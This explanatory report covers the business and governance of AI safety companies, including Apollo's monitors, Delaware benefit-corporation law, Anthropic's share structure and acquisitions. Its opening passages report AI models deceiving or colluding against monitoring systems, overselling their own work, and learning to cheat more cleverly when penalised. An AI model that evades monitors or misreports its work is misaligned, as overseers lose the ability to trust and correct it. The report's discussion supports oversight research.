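AI monitors may not keep working. Watcher's default version relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic to judge an agent's actions. Apollo expects it to improve as those models do, but the agents will improve too. According to Inc. Russia, the technology blogger Simon Willison warned that a malicious model might suspect another model was watching and try to deceive it, and said models had already cooperated to mislead a system checking them. He prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis.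 Avery Pennarun, who runs Tailscale, Apollo's partner in launching Watcher, also thinks the principles of ordinary access control apply. These methods don't depend on understanding the model, so they may keep working better than AI monitors as models improve, and many ordinary security firms already sell them.

**Detecting rare deception.** Suppose a model seriously deceives its user once in 100,000 sessions. A business that runs 10,000 sessions a year has less than a 10% chance of encountering a case that year, and may not recognise it. That business has little reason to pay for a detector. A frontier lab with many millions of sessions will have many cases, and its entire business could suffer if one became a scandal. Labs are therefore the most likely customers, so the conflicts of interest in testing a customer's models apply here too.

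Customers are also least likely to notice deception on the tasks where it is most likely. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes models overselling their own work. Its author thinks this problem is more common or more visible on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Customers who can't check the results may still be pleased with the oversold work.

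The lessons may not last either. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. If developers use a test's results in training, the test could therefore work on this year's model but fail on its successor. Labs would then need new tests for every model, which would bring a safety company repeat business without showing that its tests were keeping up with the models.

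**Basic theory.** Christiano's main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. No business can use such a plan to fix its software this year. Carol explains that companies earn money only from goods they can withhold from people who don't pay. Anyone can use a published theorem. A company could keep the theorem secret and sell tools based on it, but then other researchers couldn't check it or build on it.

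Theory might carry over to future systems better than anything learned from today's agents, because a proof about a whole class of systems doesn't depend on how earlier models behaved. But real systems may not satisfy the proof's assumptions, and it may take many years to find out, a wait that customers can't shorten.

Hobbhahn agrees that market feedback would harm this kind of work, and says that organisations such as the Alignment Research Center probably shouldn't be companies. He would also leave most AI governance research to nonprofits. But Carol notes that much of the field's money came from founders of successful companies, so a founder who gets rich selling monitors could fund theory later. That depends on the founder's generosity and on theorists having time to wait.

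Some researchers won't know at first whether anyone would buy their work. Hobbhahn suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration before these researchers choose a legal form. If the researchers find a product that also reduces extreme risk, they would start a public benefit corporation and the money would become an investment. Otherwise they would start a nonprofit and the money would be a donation.

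## Can a safety company keep its purpose as it grows or is sold?

Many founders of safety companies choose the public benefit corporation (PBC) because it lets them take investors' money and still write a mission into the company's charter. PBC status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but does much less to make them do so.

### What the law requires

A Delaware PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects, but the Delaware Code doesn't specify how. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that halved a safety team to finish a product could probably meet this standard, as long as the directors had no conflict of interest and had considered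 how the cut would affect the mission.

The people a company's mission is supposed to protect can't enforce it. Directors owe them no legal duty, and in a private company only shareholders who together own at least 2% can sue. At Goodfire's February 2026 valuation, a 2% stake was worth about $25 million. Anthropic invested only $1 million, so it would almost certainly need other shareholders to join a lawsuit.

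Shareholders who win may still get no money from the directors. A Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the three interests doesn't count as disloyal if the director had no conflict of interest. A court might still order the company to act differently.

Shareholders also depend on the company for information. A PBC must send them a statement at least every two years covering its objectives, how it measures progress, and how well it has done. The board chooses the measures, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement. Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) points out that the company also doesn't need an outside body to certify its performance. A safety company that wanted stricter rules could require public reports and outside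 certification in its charter.

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The first Delaware court decision on the duties of PBC directors, in July 2026, largely supports his view.

### The first court ruling

The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education. In early 2025 it was running out of cash. Two lenders that already owned about 25% of its shares offered $20 million on condition that they could convert their existing loans into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Converting all the loans would raise the lenders' stake to about 85%. A committee of independent directors accepted a version of the deal, and other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee hadn't looked hard enough for a better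 offer.

Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must try to get shareholders the best price reasonably available. The judge held that this rule doesn't apply to PBCs, because their directors must also balance other interests (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). He dismissed the case. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the shareholders had criticised only the search for a better price and hadn't argued that the committee was uninformed about the company's mission or the people it affected.

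A safety company's board could therefore turn down the highest bidder if it expected that bidder to shut down the company's public research. But the ruling similarly protects a board that weighs the mission and then sells to that bidder anyway. The judge left open whether courts should examine the sale of a PBC more strictly in future. A safety company could realistically lose its independence in a situation like MPower's, where the money is about to run out and directors have few choices.

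A PBC can also stop being one. Until 2020, Delaware required more than a simple majority of shareholders to approve the change, according to Cooley. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation under a similar Nevada law in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. A year later it was still telling a court that it was a benefit corporation, the Future of Life Institute reports.

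### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research began under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a project and handles its legal affairs. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company, and in January 2026 it announced that it was doing so. It expected demand for its research and evaluations to outgrow what it could supply as a nonprofit.

The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at an outside firm's valuation. Apollo hasn't published the price, and valuing early research involves a lot of guesswork. A test for scheming might earn little as a product and still be very useful to the public. Apollo said the nonprofit's remaining money would go towards the same mission, for example by supporting the science of scheming or policy work on loss of control, but it hadn't settled the details.

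The company then raised a seed round led by the venture firm Fifty Years. Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and several individuals, including the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, also took part. Apollo said its investors supported the mission and had offered more money than it accepted. It didn't disclose the amount.

PBC status probably didn't make raising money harder. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, said no investor seemed to care that Fulcrum was a PBC during its seed round, and thought the same was true of a third start-up, Theorem Labs. This is encouraging for founders who worry that a mission will put investors off. It may also mean that investors don't expect the status to affect their returns, which is reasonable given how weak its legal enforcement is. Investors who later put in hundreds of millions of dollars may look at the charter more carefully.

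Apollo also set up a separate product team so that its research could stay independent. Continuing philanthropic support partly protects the governance team and some researchers if the product sells badly. But donors may become less willing to give as the company grows, because their money could free up other funds for a product that benefits investors.

The research hasn't obviously become more commercial so far. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a shift from testing current models for scheming to studying whether and how future models will learn to scheme. Evaluations became the second priority because they can't show what the next generation of models will do. Frontier labs want tests of the models they are about to release, so the shift was moving Apollo away from the work that is easiest to sell. The monitoring team's research and product halves share what they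 learn.

But four months is a short time, and commercial pressure usually grows when a start-up needs its next round of funding. Apollo Research's staff page now lists its chief executive, Hobbhahn, under "Monitoring & Product", while Alexander Meinke leads the research. If research and product ever compete for money, the chief executive will already be closely involved with the product.

### What can a mission director block?

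Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders. Their mandate lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though he thought this would lose him his shares.

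Kokotajlo has one vote on a board of three. If the other two directors want to cancel a research programme or sell the company, he can't stop them under ordinary majority rules. His vote decides the matter only when they disagree. A larger board wouldn't help, since mission directors would have a quarter of the votes on a board of four, a fifth on a board of five, and a third on a board of six.

| Size of board | Mission directors | Votes needed for a majority | Can the other directors outvote them? |
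|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes, if both agree |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes, if all three agree |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Yes, even if one of the four disagrees |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | Yes, if all four agree |

A director with one vote still has some influence. Apollo hasn't said where it is incorporated, but if it is in Delaware, Kokotajlo could inspect the company's records to find out what the managers knew. He could also insist that the board discuss a decision at a meeting, because a Delaware board can act without one only if every director consents in writing. He could resign publicly, which would embarrass a company whose business depends on trust. But he can resign only once, and confidentiality might limit what he could say about his reasons.

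Apollo could give mission directors a veto over a few major decisions, such as selling the company, giving up PBC status or abolishing the mission seats. Venture investors often ask for such vetoes to protect their money. In its announcement, Apollo doesn't mention a veto for the mission director or explain who can remove him, though it says it is working on further safeguards. If ordinary shareholders can replace a mission director after an unwelcome vote, the seat offers little protection. Luthien's safeguard is weaker still for now, because the company has put off appointing its mission guardian.

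### Conjecture and Elicit

Conjecture and Elicit have had longer to change. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022. They had met through EleutherAI, an online group that trained open language models. They hoped to fund alignment research with investors' money and eventually with revenue from products.

Much of Conjecture's early research was on interpretability. In December 2022 its researchers published early evidence that sparse autoencoders could separate features in superposition. Goodfire later built its first product on this idea. One of the Conjecture researchers, Lee Sharkey, co-founded Apollo and later joined Goodfire.

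By early 2023 Conjecture had turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow. It also released Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool that had little to do with extreme risk. Leahy spent more time campaigning for limits on advanced AI, and his colleague Andrea Miotti founded the campaign group ControlAI.

Conjecture's founders therefore seem to have kept their purpose while changing almost everything else. Investors don't appear to have talked them out of worrying about catastrophe. But the company didn't find a large market, and its most influential interpretability work continued elsewhere. Its secrecy policy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much research it continued to do.

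Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them, found a market. It began at Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that studied how to break a hard question into small steps that people could check. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, hoped people could use this method to supervise AI systems whose work was too complicated to judge as a whole, and Ought tried the idea out in Elicit. In September 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation with $9 million from investors led by Fifty Years, the firm that later led Apollo's round. It raised another $22 million in 2025.

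Elicit still uses some of the original idea, since scientists can check the passages behind its answers. Some of its staff also wrote the essay on alignment windfalls, so they were clearly still thinking about safety after the change. But scientists pay Elicit for faster literature reviews, and they have no particular reason to pay for experiments on whether checking small steps would work with an AI system that was trying to deceive them. Ought's team moved to the company with the product, which left no separate nonprofit team to do those experiments full-time.

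### Anthropic's growth into a frontier lab

Anthropic is the most successful company to have grown out of concern about AI safety. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX provided much of the money in the next major round. In November 2026 Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

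Anthropic's 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) found in its corporate documents, already commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", so the company did not abandon a charter promise not to build powerful AI. Later versions changed only the end of the sentence, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's "long term benefit". The founders thought good safety research required access to the most capable models, so they had to build such models themselves.

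This plan also required far more money than a research company would need. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit, told TIME in 2024 that keeping up at the frontier was Anthropic's "overwhelming priority". By then Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. It has kept doing safety research but has retreated from its pledge to pause unilaterally at certain danger thresholds.

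Anthropic's founders supplemented its status as a public benefit corporation in 2023 by setting up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to choose most of its directors. Company executives picked the first trustees, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing, made before it sold shares to the public, also gave the founders more votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that they would have extra voting power for the first time. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* reports that the filing created five classes of shares, only one of which was for sale. The table is based mainly on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust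 Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Intended holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share; 49.9% of general votes altogether |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

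The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' votes decide the other three. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so if a simple majority is enough, four founders can decide most questions put to shareholders. The seven founders own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some stock options, or roughly 13% of the company. Their share of the votes is therefore about four times their share of the ownership.

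This structure should work well against an outside investor who wants Anthropic to spend less on safety. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a warning in the filing that the structure could make an unwanted takeover harder. The structure works less well if the founders themselves put growth first. The trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him or replace those directors, who also owe duties to shareholders.

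The arrangement also has to outlast the founders. Lichtenberg reports that their voting control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder couldn't replace all the directors at once. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules behind it can change.

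Anthropic's founders would face financial pressure even if no outside shareholder had a vote. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion. At that rate it would bring in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in the coming year. Anthropic has plenty of cash, so it could afford to delay a model for a while, but a long pause would be extremely expensive.

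On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Going public may have made such a promise slightly easier to enforce, because a shareholder now needs only $2 million worth of shares to sue over the balancing duty, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50. While Anthropic was private, the threshold was 2% of the company, worth more than $20 billion at the offering price. Directors would still have the same strong legal defences.

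Investors don't always take control of the companies they fund. Anthropic's founders kept control while raising more money than any safety company is likely to need. But they did it by becoming a frontier lab, whose models Apollo and Gray Swan test. A smaller company with less to offer investors would find it much harder to get the same terms.

### Sales to larger companies

A sale can change a company's purpose faster than growth does. Several AI testing and security firms have been sold since 2024, mostly to large companies that wanted to add AI protection to what they already offered.

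| Company | Buyer | Deal announced | Public work after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco, networking and security | 2024 | Published tests of DeepSeek's R1 model with University of Pennsylvania researchers |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks, security | 2025 | Its earlier open-source tools, such as ModelScan, remain free to use |
| Lakera | Check Point, security | 2025 | Released an open benchmark for the security of AI agents with AISI |
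| Promptfoo | OpenAI, frontier lab | 2026 | OpenAI said it would continue the open-source testing tool |
| Faculty | Accenture, consulting | 2026 | Too early to judge |

Protect AI and Lakera were two of the three security firms that received most of the venture capital in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*'s dataset, so a good part of that money went to firms that have since been taken over. In March 2025, according to Contrary Research, the computing company CoreWeave bought a related firm, Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking AI experiments.

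Robust Intelligence and Lakera both continued to publish research after they were sold. Within months of joining Cisco, Robust Intelligence's team reported that all 50 harmful prompts it tried on DeepSeek's R1 got past the model's safeguards. Cisco had good reason to publish this, since it sells protection against such attacks and doesn't compete with DeepSeek. These examples can't show how much research the new owners decided not to publish, or whether the teams would have chosen different topics on their own.

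These acquisitions also provide little evidence about companies that work on extreme risk. Robust Intelligence, Protect AI and Lakera mainly protected businesses from attacks and faulty software, and their buyers wanted them to continue that work. Promptfoo is a closer comparison for Goodfire or Apollo because its buyer, OpenAI, is a frontier lab. Many companies used Promptfoo to test AI applications built on models from different developers. OpenAI now owns a tool that might reveal weaknesses in its own models or favor them in comparisons. Users can check Promptfoo's open-source code for such bias. Outsiders could check much less if an acquired team tested models privately.

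### Why the survivors can mislead

Apollo, Conjecture, Elicit and Anthropic are too small a sample for estimating how often a safety company keeps its purpose. They also had very different products and amounts of money, and Apollo has been a company for less than a year.

The companies people remember aren't a fair sample either. Suppose 10 of 20 safety companies drift towards ordinary products, and six of those survive because the new products sell better, while only two of the other 10 survive. Someone who looked only at the eight survivors would conclude that 75% of safety companies drift, when the true figure is 50%.

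Researchers could make a different mistake and underestimate drift if companies that drift stop calling themselves safety companies. If five of the six that drifted left the field's directories for this reason, the directories would list only one that had drifted and two that had kept their purpose. Researchers using them would conclude that a third of safety companies drift. A better estimate would require a list of safety companies made when they were founded, including those that later closed, and a yearly record of each one's work.

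Successful companies also get more attention. Lawyers, journalists and critics examine Anthropic's governance because the company is worth more than a trillion dollars. A start-up that turned down a profitable but harmful contract and closed six months later might have kept its purpose better than any of the four, but left almost no public record.

### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

In 2023, before he founded Goodfire, its chief executive, Eric Ho, argued that for-profit safety organisations could grow much faster than nonprofits, and that start-ups working on short-term safety problems would also position themselves to tackle long-term ones, according to Contrary Research. By the summer of 2026 Goodfire was valuable enough for a frontier lab to consider buying it.

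OpenAI was then trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times, The Information reported. A senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial arrangement, according to ITHome's account of that reporting. The companies didn't agree on a purchase. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. In November, OpenAI instead brought Goodfire into its pilot of embedded assessments.

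A sale to OpenAI could have let Goodfire apply its methods to some of the world's most capable models sooner. Its researchers would have had fewer problems getting access to them, and OpenAI might have caught faults during training that outsiders would never see. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had little reason to let an OpenAI subsidiary examine their models. OpenAI would also have decided which of Goodfire's findings to publish and whether to use intentional design in its largest training runs, where McGrath's conditions would have been much harder to enforce.

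Goodfire reportedly stayed independent for a commercial reason, so its decision isn't good evidence that its mission would survive a better offer. At $5 billion, the investors who bought 12% of Goodfire in February for $150 million would have received about $600 million, four times their money in less than a year. A tenfold return would require Goodfire to reach $12.5 billion. If the investors counted every other outcome as worthless and ignored the delay, they would do better on average by waiting only if the chance of reaching that value was more than 40%. At an offer of $10 billion, the chance would have to be more than 80%.

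If Goodfire is a Delaware PBC, the 2026 ruling suggests that its board could lawfully refuse either offer to protect its mission. Shareholders who disagreed could still try to elect directors who would accept, but their chances would depend on voting rights that Goodfire hasn't made public.
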